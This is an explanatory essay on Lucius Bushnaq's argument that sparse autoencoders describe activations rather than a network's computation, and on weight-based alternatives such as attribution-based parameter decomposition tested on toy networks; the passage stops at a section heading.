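# Lucius Bushnaq's case against sparse autoencoders and for interpreting a network's parameters

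## What sparse autoencoders do and what Bushnaq disputes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. In 2023 and 2024 the sparse autoencoder (SAE) became its most popular tool. An SAE is a small extra network that breaks the activity inside a large network into thousands or millions of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers collect the inputs on which a direction is active, identify what those inputs have in common (Arabic script, say, or legal boilerplate), and interpret the direction as one of the network's concepts. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, disputes that last step, arguing that the directions often describe the data passing through the network rather than the computation the network performs on it. He and several colleagues have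 developed methods that take apart the network's weights instead of its activity.

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. SAEs work on its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes new activations for every token at every layer, but its weights don't change from token to token. In a plain-language summary of its researchers' latest method, Goodfire likens the activations to the model's thoughts and the weights to its code.

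### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Reading a network's activations one neuron at a time often fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation they offer is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. This works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. For example, three arrows can fit in a two-dimensional plane at 120 degrees to one another. You can tell which arrow is on if only one is on at a time, but the readings interfere when two are on at once. The interference is much milder in a layer with thousands of dimensions, which has room for a great many directions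 that are almost perpendicular.

An SAE tries to undo this packing. It approximates the activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, each f is a strength that cannot fall below zero, and b is a constant offset. A direction together with its strength is a latent, and the full set of latents is the dictionary, which usually has far more entries than the layer has dimensions. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths:

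f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

The SAE learns Wₑ and bₑ in training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which is how most latents stay silent. The second half, the decoder, adds up the active directions to give a rebuilt activation x̂. Training then adjusts both halves to make one quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the latents' strengths. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs this way on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

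Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4) on some input, λ is 0.1 and b is zero. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds the activations perfectly at strengths 3 and 4, and the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Silencing the second latent would reduce the penalty by 0.4 but add an error of 4² = 16. A third latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) could rebuild (3, 4) by itself at strength 5, which would lower the loss to 0.5. If (3, 4) is common in the data, training will favour a dictionary with a dedicated entry for it. This calculation doesn't depend on the next layer, so the dedicated entry would give the lower loss even if the next layer used the two neurons as separate quantities.

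Bricken and colleagues deliberately left downstream effects out of the training so that they could later use those effects to check the features they found. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also avoided some more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because they worried that these might recover features the model itself cannot access. So researchers at Anthropic, where they worked, had a version of Bushnaq's worry before he began campaigning on it.

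The tendency to form dedicated entries appears in practice as feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad latent when researchers enlarge the dictionary. For example, narrower latents, including one for "giraffe", might replace a latent for "animal", and a still larger dictionary might have a latent for "fat giraffe". Bricken and colleagues documented feature splitting for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters and digits. Their 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64 text, their 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and their 16,384-latent dictionary had many more.

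Researchers disagree about what splitting means. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of very fine features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. Their three base64 latents lend the idea some support. One fired mostly on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that turned out to encode ordinary text. The digit latent also made another digit less likely as the next token, which fits the way the tokeniser groups digits together. So at least some splits track a real difference in what the model predicts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) treats splitting as a defect, because in the extreme a dictionary could assign a separate latent to every training example, memorising the data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review whose many authors include Bushnaq, lists splitting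 among the difficulties of sparse dictionaries but adds that researchers debate whether it is a problem at all.

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary like an SAE, but it is trained to predict a layer's output activations from its input activations. It therefore imitates what the layer does to its input, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the activations it is given.

### Bushnaq's work

Bushnaq worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, before he moved to Goodfire. He developed his criticism of SAEs while searching for a replacement, and did much of this work with other researchers.

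- September 2023: Bushnaq, by then at Apollo, defends interpretability research in a public discussion with the critic Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. The transcript *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* records it.
- December 2023: On LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI alignment takes place, he comments under a dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* His comment, a thought experiment about a model that draws animals, is an early statement of the case against SAEs.
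- 8 January 2025: Bilal Chughtai and Bushnaq, both at Apollo, publish the post "Activation space interpretability may be doomed".
- 25 January 2025: Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, present attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), their first method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms.
- 27 June 2025: Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, follow with SPD, which is cheaper to run and less sensitive to its settings. All three are now at Goodfire, though Bushnaq and Braun did most of the work at Apollo.
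- 5 May 2026: Bushnaq and colleagues announce adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and apply it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq base their January 2025 post on a distinction between two things that researchers call "features". Features of the activations are whatever helps to explain the statistical structure of the numbers at a given layer. Features of the model are the variables that the network itself uses in its computations. They suggest one way to define each idea precisely.

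The right features of the activations are those that describe a layer's activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are instead chosen to make a causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. In this graph, each feature is a node, and an edge joins two nodes where the earlier one helps to compute the later one. A simple graph has few edges and separate modules for circuits that do separate jobs.

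These two tests can give conflicting results, as the two-neuron layer above shows. Suppose the next layer uses the first neuron for one purpose and the second for another. With the neurons as features, the graph has two nodes with one outgoing edge each. Adding the dedicated latent for (3, 4) increases this to three nodes and four edges, because the new latent affects both purposes. This makes the computation harder to follow, even though the activations now have a shorter description.

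Chughtai and Bushnaq expect the same thing on a large scale. Training data contain far more statistical structure than a finite network can learn to use, and much of the unused structure survives in the activations because they are transformed inputs. The network's arithmetic also leaves by-products that no later layer uses. An SAE cannot distinguish either of these from the variables the network uses in its computation. Sharkey and colleagues make the related point that a direction in activation space interacts with the network's mechanisms but is not itself one of them, so anyone who wants to find the mechanisms has to do a second, often laborious, analysis after applying the SAE.

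Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledge most of the limits of their claim. They wrote "may be doomed" in the title, and one of them agreed in the comments that the post contains no knockdown argument. They criticize work that explains the inputs and outputs of layers in isolation, which includes ordinary SAEs but not transcoders. It also excludes end-to-end SAEs, which researchers train to preserve the network's final output and not just one layer's activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq consider both methods steps in the right direction because they use more of the network's structure, but doubt that the standard version of any public technique escapes all of their objections. Bushnaq and colleagues also object that a transcoder replaces a layer with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to connect the resulting account to the weights and nonlinearities that do the computing.

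The post alone does not establish that the weights are the right thing to decompose. It lists decomposing them as one of three remedies, along with making better guesses about how networks structure their computations and using activations or gradients from several layers at once. According to the post, researchers also have a good reason to prefer activations, since a network has vastly more weights than a layer has dimensions. Braun and colleagues make the positive argument for weights. They argue that everything a network learns in training is stored in its weights, so the weights are the natural place to look for its mechanisms, including any that spread over several neurons, attention heads or layers.

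Some readers of the post objected that one could start from SAE latents and correct them later by examining what the rest of the network does with them. The reply was that one could do the same with raw neurons, which represent the activations with no error. If finding the features requires information about later computations, the decomposition has not done what people wanted it to do. This seems right as an answer to anyone who holds that SAEs reveal the network's own variables. It is less persuasive to someone who values SAE latents because people can interpret them, which is rarely true of raw neurons.

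Bushnaq sets his standard for interpretability by what he wants from it, which is a proper science of intelligence. In his shortform, a running thread of brief posts on LessWrong, he writes that studying existing neural networks is the best way to approach such a science. He thinks that much of the important work on aligning a superintelligence, which means getting it to pursue what people intend, can hardly start without a basic grasp of that science. For example, nobody can write the instruction to copy a strawberry without destroying the world in mathematics, because nobody knows what such fuzzy concepts correspond to in mathematics or code. Yet GPT-4 answers questions about strawberries correctly, and finding out how might remove some of the confusion.

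Bushnaq does not ask for a complete inventory of what a network stores. He guesses that much of what GPT-4's weights hold is memorised facts and common word sequences, which will stop being interesting once researchers know how to separate them from the rest. But he thinks researchers have to understand the rest as computation. A latent that activates on strawberries shows that the information is present at some layer, but not what the network does with it. Bushnaq doubts that there is time to finish this project and concludes that humanity should probably try to gain more time.

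Someone who only wants a monitoring tool, such as an alarm that goes off when a model handles a dangerous topic, needs much less. The latent has to track the topic reliably, but whether later layers use it as a variable is secondary. One commenter on the post similarly argued that it would already be amazing to know which human-readable concepts a model represents, even without knowing the exact structure it uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq had anticipated this argument and did not fully accept it. They warn that a feature with no clean causal relation to the computation can mislead a monitor too. The risk is plausibly greatest when the inputs change, since a latent that follows a correlation in the data may stop tracking the topic once that correlation breaks. Bushnaq and colleagues say that activation-based methods make it difficult to achieve practical goals such as prediction on unfamiliar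 data and precise edits to a model's weights.

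## Thought experiments in which activations mislead about the computation

In December 2023 a LessWrong reader described what looked like clear evidence of superposition. If an SAE has sixteen times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and half the latents are interpretable, then the layer seems to hold eight times as many concepts as it has dimensions. Bushnaq answered with the thought experiment about a model that draws animals, in which the latents are easy to interpret but the network does not compute with them.

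### The network that draws animals

In one thought experiment, a network draws a giraffe when you type "draw me a giraffe". Its first thirty layers summarise the request in fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail. The next thirty layers turn those numbers into shapes by purely geometric rules. These later layers use no information about the giraffe except those fifty numbers.

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on activations from the second half, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal. Bushnaq guesses that the latents would be "giraffe", "elephant" and so on, because a single animal latent can stand in for a whole set of attribute values. The researcher might then conclude that the network packs a huge number of animal variables into a small space. But if someone set the fifty numbers by hand to fit a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, even if the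 training data contained no unicorns and the first thirty layers could not produce those settings. A list of animals can't explain this, so you need to know what the later layers do with the fifty numbers.

Bushnaq thinks this mismatch is typical. Good summary variables can vary independently, as the temperature and volume of a gas do. But sparse variables carry a lot of information about each other, so they are partly redundant, and an efficient algorithm would compress them into something denser. On this view, the sparsity penalty selects against the kind of variable a network that generalises well would use.

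Another commenter called this a great critique but doubted that it carries over to language models. The drawing network does one thing on every input, whereas a language model can do a huge number of things and does roughly one of them at a time. A code with separate variables for every task would waste most of its capacity on combinations that make no sense, such as the height of an animal in a drawing together with the mood of a Latin verb. So the model reuses the same dimensions for different tasks, and the variables for any one task are inactive most of the time, even if they combine freely within that task. The SAE also has a limited number of latents to cover all the tasks, so it may do better to use 50 latents for the attributes than 1,000 for individual animals.

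This is a good reply to the claim that sparsity always works against compositional variables, but it makes the result depend on the size of the dictionary. With 1,000 tasks like the drawing task, 50,000 latents would cover every attribute and a million would cover every animal. Researchers already train dictionaries with millions of latents. Even when the SAE learns the attributes, it does so because the dictionary is too small to cover every animal, not because the later layers use the attributes.

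### Four cases from the January 2025 post

In "Activation space interpretability may be doomed", Chughtai and Bushnaq replace the drawing network with four simpler cases. For each case, we can ask whether two networks could have identical activations at some layer but use them differently afterwards. If they could, any method that uses only those activations must give the same answer for both networks, and will be wrong about at least one. This shows that the method doesn't always find the features of the model, meaning the variables its own computations use, but it doesn't show how often the method goes wrong on real networks.

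**A curve that the network does not use.** A network takes two numbers, x and y, and computes some function of them, such as x + y. It treats x and y as independent, but all the data happen to lie on a complicated curve, such as a spiral. An SAE could learn latents for short stretches of the spiral, although the network would add x and y in the same way for a point far from it. A different network could have the same activations but use the position along the spiral in its later layers.

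Thought experiments show that this mistake is possible, but not how common it is. There are reasonable guesses on both sides. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect activations to contain plenty of structure that the model doesn't use. A commenter in the 2023 discussion had argued that a model has probably learned to use most clusters in its activations, because training on next-token prediction rewards it for learning almost any correlation.

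Looking at two layers does not automatically help either. One reader imagined a layer that only rotates the plane. A transcoder trained on that layer could still learn a latent for each stretch of the curve and map it to the rotated stretch. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that standard transcoders have this problem.

**The wrong 500 directions.** This time the curve runs through a ten-dimensional space, and the network does use it. An SAE with 500 latents might cover the curve with 500 segments, only a few of them active at once. Suppose the network instead represents the curve with 100 directions, spaced more coarsely than the SAE's in most places and much more finely in a few crucial ones. Most of the 500 latents will then match none of the network's directions. Shrinking the dictionary to 100 entries wouldn't fix this, because training on reconstruction error places latents where they best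 reconstruct the data, and the network may need precision elsewhere.

SAEs do produce such segments. Chughtai and Bushnaq found a set of them at the start of GPT-2 small, an early language model, where they correspond to the positional encoding, which marks each token's position in the text. They point out that this curve was easy to recognise, and that researchers usually won't know in advance that a curve is there. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* likewise describes individual latents as partial views of a curved shape. The 100 directions, however, are an assumption of the example, and GPT-2's positional encoding does not show that later layers divide the curve differently from the SAE.

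**Colour and shape.** A layer represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn a factored set, {blue, red, square, circle}, or a composed set with one latent for each object. The average number of active latents, called L0, is 2 for the factored set and 1 for the composed set, so the SAE will learn the composed set.

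Changing λ, the strength of the sparsity penalty, probably won't help. Suppose the activation for a blue square is the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. The factored set reconstructs it with two latents, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The composed set reconstructs it with one "blue square" latent at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the composed set has the lower loss at every positive λ. Limiting the dictionary's size makes no difference here, because both sets have four entries. It would matter with three colours and three shapes, where the factored set has six entries and the composed set has nine.

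In the comments, Bushnaq conceded that SAEs sometimes do find factored features. If each of two factors has nine features, k of which are active at a time, then 2k factored latents are active. A composed latent represents one feature from each factor and is active when both are, so k² composed latents are active. The composed set has fewer active latents at k = 1 (1 versus 2), the two sets are equal at k = 2, and the factored set has fewer at k = 3 (6 versus 9). At k = 3, a well-tuned SAE would therefore learn the 18 factored features rather than the 81 composed ones.

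That calculation counts active latents, which some newer SAEs limit directly. An L1 penalty instead adds up their strengths, and by that measure the composed set can still be sparser. Suppose the features are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and exactly three are active in each factor. Nine composed latents, each at a strength of about 0.47, then reconstruct the activation with a total strength of 4.2, while the factored set needs 6.

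Bushnaq's main point still holds despite his concession. The network might use the 81 composed features even where the 18 factored ones are sparser, perhaps because they suit its later computations better. One commenter objected that you could notice the colour-and-shape structure without looking at later layers. Bushnaq agreed, but replied that activations can contain structure the model doesn't use. A network that reads colour and shape separately could have the same activations as one that stores a separate fact about each of the four objects. This case therefore refutes the claim that the sparsest dictionary must be the one the network uses.

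An earlier experiment had a related problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models* concludes that SAEs trained on artificial data built from sets of features learn common combinations of those features instead of the individual features. A reader then showed that the features intended for the first dataset were not its true ones, and the post's author agreed. The reader had a similar objection to the second dataset. It is hard to say which set of features should count as the true one when there are no later layers to use the data.

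**Ten neurons that compute x².** A layer receives one number, x, and has to output x². Each of its ten neurons computes ReLU(ax + b) with its own a and b, and the output is a weighted sum of the ten. You can see the problem with three neurons:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

The network's output equals x² at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and is close to it in between. The activations at x = 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), and the only direction that affects the output is (1, 2, 2). You can't identify this direction from the activations alone, because changing the output weights to (1, 0, 0) would make the network output x instead of x² without changing the activations.

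In the ten-neuron version, nine perpendicular directions have no effect on the output. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect an SAE to find several directions in this space, probably none of them the one that affects the output. They expect the same of principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions along which the activations vary most. Readers tried PCA and found two dominant directions. One reader explained that, without the offsets b, all activations for positive x are multiples of one vector and those for negative x are multiples of another. Another reader recovered the correct direction by running PCA on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations. This works because the gradients, unlike the activations, contain the output weights.

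In such a small network, you could just read the output weights, so Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons, and writes the results to a 10,000-dimensional space. Each neuron helps compute twenty functions on average, so the functions' ten-dimensional subspaces overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each matters to later layers. An SAE would split the subspaces into many directions, most of which would look roughly related to some task. Researchers might not notice the problem until they tried to trace the effects on the next layer and found them tangled. High interpretability scores wouldn't rule this problem out. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) warns that such scores don't guarantee that latents are relevant to the computation.

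The small version is a proof that activations alone are not enough, but the large version is a conjecture about how real networks work. One critic accepted that an SAE might use five to ten latents for x², but pointed out that these would still be active on the right inputs and that a transcoder could find x² further on. Based on the empirical results, he also tentatively doubted that such leftovers overwhelm SAEs. Bushnaq thought a standard transcoder could probably find x², but would struggle because it would have to combine many latents.

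### Features that do not form a dictionary

All four cases leave open the possibility that a correct dictionary exists and the SAE merely fails to find it. In his shortform, Bushnaq argues that there may be no correct dictionary to find. He separates three assumptions that researchers often make:

1. Each feature is a single number.
2. A circuit can read that number, at least approximately, by projecting the activations onto a direction.
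3. The activations are the sum of all the features' directions, each multiplied by its number.

He thinks many people treat the third as a consequence of the other two, and he gives a counterexample.

In one thought experiment, a language model has directions for 1,000 animals, all of which lie in a 50-dimensional space. Fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, span the same space. Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to work out that a furry animal may bother people with allergies. The model may also use the size direction for houses and economies. So both the animals and the attributes are features of the model.

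Either set can describe the activation vector a completely. If c and f are the animals' values and directions, and g and h are the attributes' values and directions, then:

a = c₁f₁ + … + c₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀ = g₁h₁ + … + g₅₀h₅₀

A dictionary with all 1,050 features at their proper values would add up to 2a, which is too large. Halving every value would correct the sum but make the values wrong. Suppose size and trunk length are perpendicular directions, and the elephant direction is 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the second. When an elephant is present, the elephant circuit reads 1, but the halved dictionary has "elephant" at 0.5, "size" at 0.4 and "trunk length" at 0.3. In a causal graph built from these entries, the elephant circuit gets only half of its input from the elephant node, with another 0.32 from size and 0.18 from trunk length. Similarly, the size circuit gets half of its input from the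 elephant node. With the full 1,050 features, each animal circuit has connections to fifty attributes and each attribute circuit to a thousand animals.

Using only one of the sets doesn't solve the problem, because it makes half of the circuits simple and the other half complicated. Bushnaq proposes looking for the circuits first, by decomposing the weights, and then seeing which directions each circuit reads.

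David Chanin, who posts as chanind, objected that the attributes are the real units in this example and the animals are combinations of attributes that often occur together. The model cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes, so it couldn't distinguish a rabbit from an elephant if both had the same ones. He compared this to the problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find "True Features"?*, where a dictionary should learn "red" and "triangle" rather than "red triangle". In his view, a true elephant feature would need its own label direction, separate from any attribute.

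Bushnaq accepted that an elephant in this model always comes with its attributes. But the model can still add "tiny" to "elephant", with interference of around 1/√50 (0.14) between the two readings. Calling the attributes the base units also doesn't make the elephant circuits easier to follow in a graph of attributes. You could call the neurons the base units for the same reason, and a graph of neurons is hard to understand too.

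Adam Newgas sided with Chanin and added an objection about fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Suppose the model learns the Scrabble score of each animal's name during fine-tuning. An old circuit for the fact that elephants fear mice would still check for "grey and big and mammal", while new circuits would check for those attributes plus a high Scrabble score. Both would be hard to describe with a tool that had labelled the old combination "elephant". If the model had a separate elephant label, the old and new circuits would at least share it.

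Bushnaq called this a good example of something to watch for, and agreed that a tool should not merge the two directions. But he argued that fine-tuning could shift the elephant direction in an ordinary model too, so that old and new circuits read slightly different versions of it. He also suggested a modified example with 1,000 animals in 100 dimensions, where fifty dimensions carry attributes and fifty are random. He expected the same difficulty there but did not work through the example. The difficulty seems to arise only if the animal circuits read the whole animal direction. If they read only the random part, that part works as Chanin's label, and a dictionary of labels and attributes gives every circuit the value it uses.

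The original example shows that the third assumption doesn't follow from the first two. Bushnaq also claims that real language models often violate it, but he calls this a "dumb guess". He makes the guess because these models seem to contain many circuits, and he sees little reason for the circuits to share one set of directions.

### Steering, readable concepts and repair

Several readers thought SAE users could catch these mistakes after the fact. One suggested steering, which means changing a latent's strength while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. This reader thought a reliable check would help researchers develop better methods, but didn't claim that steering would find the right features by itself.

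Steering can correctly rule out some directions, such as (2, −1, 0) in the three-neuron example, where a push along that direction leaves the output unchanged. But a push along (1, 0, 0) changes the output even though the direction the network uses is (1, 2, 2). Steering can therefore show that a direction overlaps with a feature of the model without showing that it is one. It could also mislead in the spiral example, where moving the activations along the curve changes x and y and so usually changes their sum. The reply to the proponents of steering raised a similar problem, which is how to tell a true feature from a direction merely close to one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* shows that even an intervention that has the intended effect on a model's behaviour can give a false picture of how the model produces it.

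The critic who had defended the x² latents also argued that if a dictionary divides things in the wrong places, people can repair it by looking at what later layers do with its latents. Bushnaq replied that anyone could repair raw neurons in the same way.

The critic called that a fair point but argued that human-readable concepts are useful even if the network divides them differently. Recognising "red square" is much easier than finding any concept in a list of neuron activations, and adjusting an SAE's dictionary could keep most of that benefit. In the colour-and-shape case, the combined effect of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers should equal the effect of "red", because nothing else in that space is red. The critic saw no real sense in which the composed latents misrepresent the network.

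This second argument is harder to dismiss, but it depends on how readable SAE latents are in practice, which the critic was often sceptical about too. Another commenter pointed out that readability also matters for weights. You could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it was safe, because you would not know what A and B were. A method that starts from the weights will therefore still need data to identify what the mechanisms it finds are about.

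## Decomposing the weights: description length, method and tests on toy networks

Bushnaq's proposal to look for a network's circuits before its features requires a rule for dividing up the weights. You can write any matrix as a sum of other matrices in infinitely many ways, and most of those sums have nothing to do with how the network works. He and his co-authors take their rule from the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of data is the shortest one that is accurate enough. Other researchers have applied the same principle to SAEs, so the disagreement is about what to describe.

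### Describing activations in fewer bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending a layer's activations to a friend. For each token, you send the index and strength of every active latent, and the friend rebuilds the activations from the dictionary. The cost is roughly

bits per token ≈ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where L0 is the average number of active latents, D is the size of the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each strength. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active at a time, needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 raw activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits, although the comparison flatters the SAE, which captures only 93% of the variance.

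At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active at a time, but its index alone would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The ordinary SAE needs fewer bits either way.) Choosing the sparsest dictionary would lead to this absurd one, which counting bits rules out. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore propose the MDL-SAE, which is the SAE with the shortest description at a given reconstruction error. On images of handwritten digits, its latents were pen strokes, whereas sparser SAEs learned something close to whole digits and denser ones learned small fragments.

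Counting bits also limits feature splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE could have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version always has the lower L0. But if A and B are independent, recording which latents are active takes about 0.95 bits per input with three latents and 0.94 with two, so minimizing description length avoids the split. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, three latents take only 0.69 bits, so minimizing description length favors the split.

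The result depends only on how often A and B occur together in the data, so an MDL-SAE has the same problem as an ordinary SAE in the colour-and-shape case.

### Describing the weights in use

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) applies the principle to the weights. Braun and colleagues treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ, and split it into C parameter components of the same length:

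θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

They look for components that meet three criteria:

1. Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
2. Minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible to process any one input.
3. Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Without the third criterion, treating the whole network as one component would count as a valid decomposition. The second criterion excludes a list of individual neurons, which would be accurate but longer than necessary.

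Braun and colleagues measure a component's simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A component may have a matrix in every layer, so they sum the ranks of all its matrices.

They derive this measure from description length. Suppose first that every component is a single rank-one matrix. To describe what the network uses on an input, you list the components in use, spending log₂ C bits on each one's index and α bits on how strongly it affects the output. Now suppose that two of these matrices are always in use together. Listing them separately costs 2 log₂ C + 2α bits, but a single rank-two component needs only one index and costs log₂ C + 2α. In general:

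bits for input x = sum over the components used on x of (log₂ C + α × total rank)

With 1,024 components and α = 8, a pair that the network always uses together takes 36 bits to describe as two components and 26 as one. If the network uses the two on different inputs, describing the one in use takes 18 bits when they are separate and 26 when they are merged. The shortest description therefore groups weights according to whether the network uses them together.

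Researchers still have to choose α, which sets how fine the decomposition is. At α = 0 everything merges into one component, and at very large values every component has rank one. This is a little like choosing the size of an SAE's dictionary, but raising α can't split components further once they have rank one.

The number of components in use and their ranks change in jumps, so gradient-based training can't minimise them directly, and APD uses substitutes. For each batch of inputs, it runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network again with only the components that have the largest estimated effects, up to a fixed average of k per input, and adjusts them to reproduce the original output. One penalty keeps the sum of all components close to θ. Another pushes the components in use towards low rank by reducing their singular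 values, which are the strengths of a matrix's separate rank-one parts.

All this assumes that a network's mechanisms add up linearly in its weights. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity and say that whether it holds for real networks is an empirical question.

### The first toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. The first, the toy model of superposition, has to squeeze its input features through a layer with fewer dimensions and then rebuild them:

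x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. When a feature is absent, you can remove its column with almost no effect on the output, so the columns are good candidates for the true mechanisms. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, cannot find them, because with 5 features in 2 dimensions it gives at most two parts.

APD found all five. The average cosine similarity between its components and the true columns, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.998. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, it was 0.996. But the components were too short, at about 0.89 of the correct length in the first case and 0.94 in the second. Braun and colleagues suspect that optimizing for simplicity conflicted with reproducing the output.

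The second network has 50 neurons and learns 100 functions, each of the form xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). For each function, APD found a component that relied on roughly the same neurons as the original network. Braun and colleagues then switched off half of the components at random. The output barely changed if the components for the active inputs stayed on, but the error rose sharply if those components were switched off. Some components also partly computed a second function. This was more common in the third network, which spreads its 50 neurons over two layers, though APD still found components that spanned both layers.

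APD was hard to use even at this scale. It often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer, and the case with 5 features in 2 dimensions worked only after the researchers changed how APD estimated each component's effect. Users also have to choose k in advance, which they wouldn't know how to do for a real network. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network.

Later work weakened the second test. The 100 inputs enter the network along random directions that are not quite perpendicular, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026; first posted on LessWrong in 2025) showed that the 50 neurons in effect learn ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M corrects for the leakage. Without M, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes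 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. The network's advantage grew with the size of M, up to a limit, and disappeared as soon as it was fine-tuned without M.

So the network probably does not compute 100 functions in superposition. APD may still have described its weights correctly, but the result is no longer good evidence that APD can separate functions that really share too few neurons. Braun and colleagues had suspected that their network might differ from true computation in superposition, and called what it does "compressed computation" to avoid confusion.

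A better test may now be available. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the path that carries the leakage and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, which gives large errors more weight. The network then learned all 100 functions about equally well. Each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. The researchers have worked out most of how this network operates and plan to test parameter decomposition methods on it. Heimersheim also co-authored the APD paper and the re-examination by Bhagat and colleagues.

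### Why unimportant parts must be removable in any combination

In training, APD switches off all the supposedly unused components together and checks the output. A decomposition can pass that check and still be worthless, as Bushnaq and colleagues show in the 2026 paper on adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Their example has one component θₓ for each training input x, which gives the right output on x when used alone, and one more component equal to the network's weights θ minus the sum of the others. These components add up to θ, and a single one reproduces the output on each training input. But they are just a lookup table of the training data, which you could build without looking inside the network and which wouldn't help with a new input.

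A smaller example shows how to detect the trick. Suppose a network has one mechanism, v, which it uses on ten kinds of input. A false decomposition contains ten copies of v, one for each kind of input, and a remainder of −9v, so the total is correct: 10v − 9v = v. On any input, the matching copy gives the right contribution if everything else is off. But switching on all ten copies without the remainder gives ten times the right contribution, and switching on one copy with the remainder gives −8 times the right contribution.

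The stricter criterion, which Braun and colleagues had already stated in an appendix to the APD paper, excludes such cases. If some components are unimportant on an input, you should be able to remove them fully, partly or not at all, in any combination, without changing the output. In the example, nine copies and the remainder are supposedly unimportant on each input, yet the contribution ranges from −8 to 10 times the right amount depending on how much of each you remove. Two components that cancel out both count as important under this criterion, because removing only one changes the output, even though removing both does not.

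Researchers need this property to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole network. If one set of components explains the output on x₁ and another explains it on x₂, the two sets together should still give the right output on both inputs. In the false decomposition, combining the explanations for two kinds of input doubles the contribution on each.

The same criterion supports the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting. When a layer only applies a linear map, a transcoder can keep getting sparser by adding narrower latents. Braun and colleagues argue that parameter components can't multiply like this because they have to add up to the original weights. The ten copies show that this condition isn't enough, since a remainder can always correct the total. But the criterion also requires an extra copy to have no effect on inputs where it is supposedly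 unimportant, and a copy of v does affect them. This argument assumes an ideal decomposition, and a trained one meets the criterion only approximately.

### SPD: random masks

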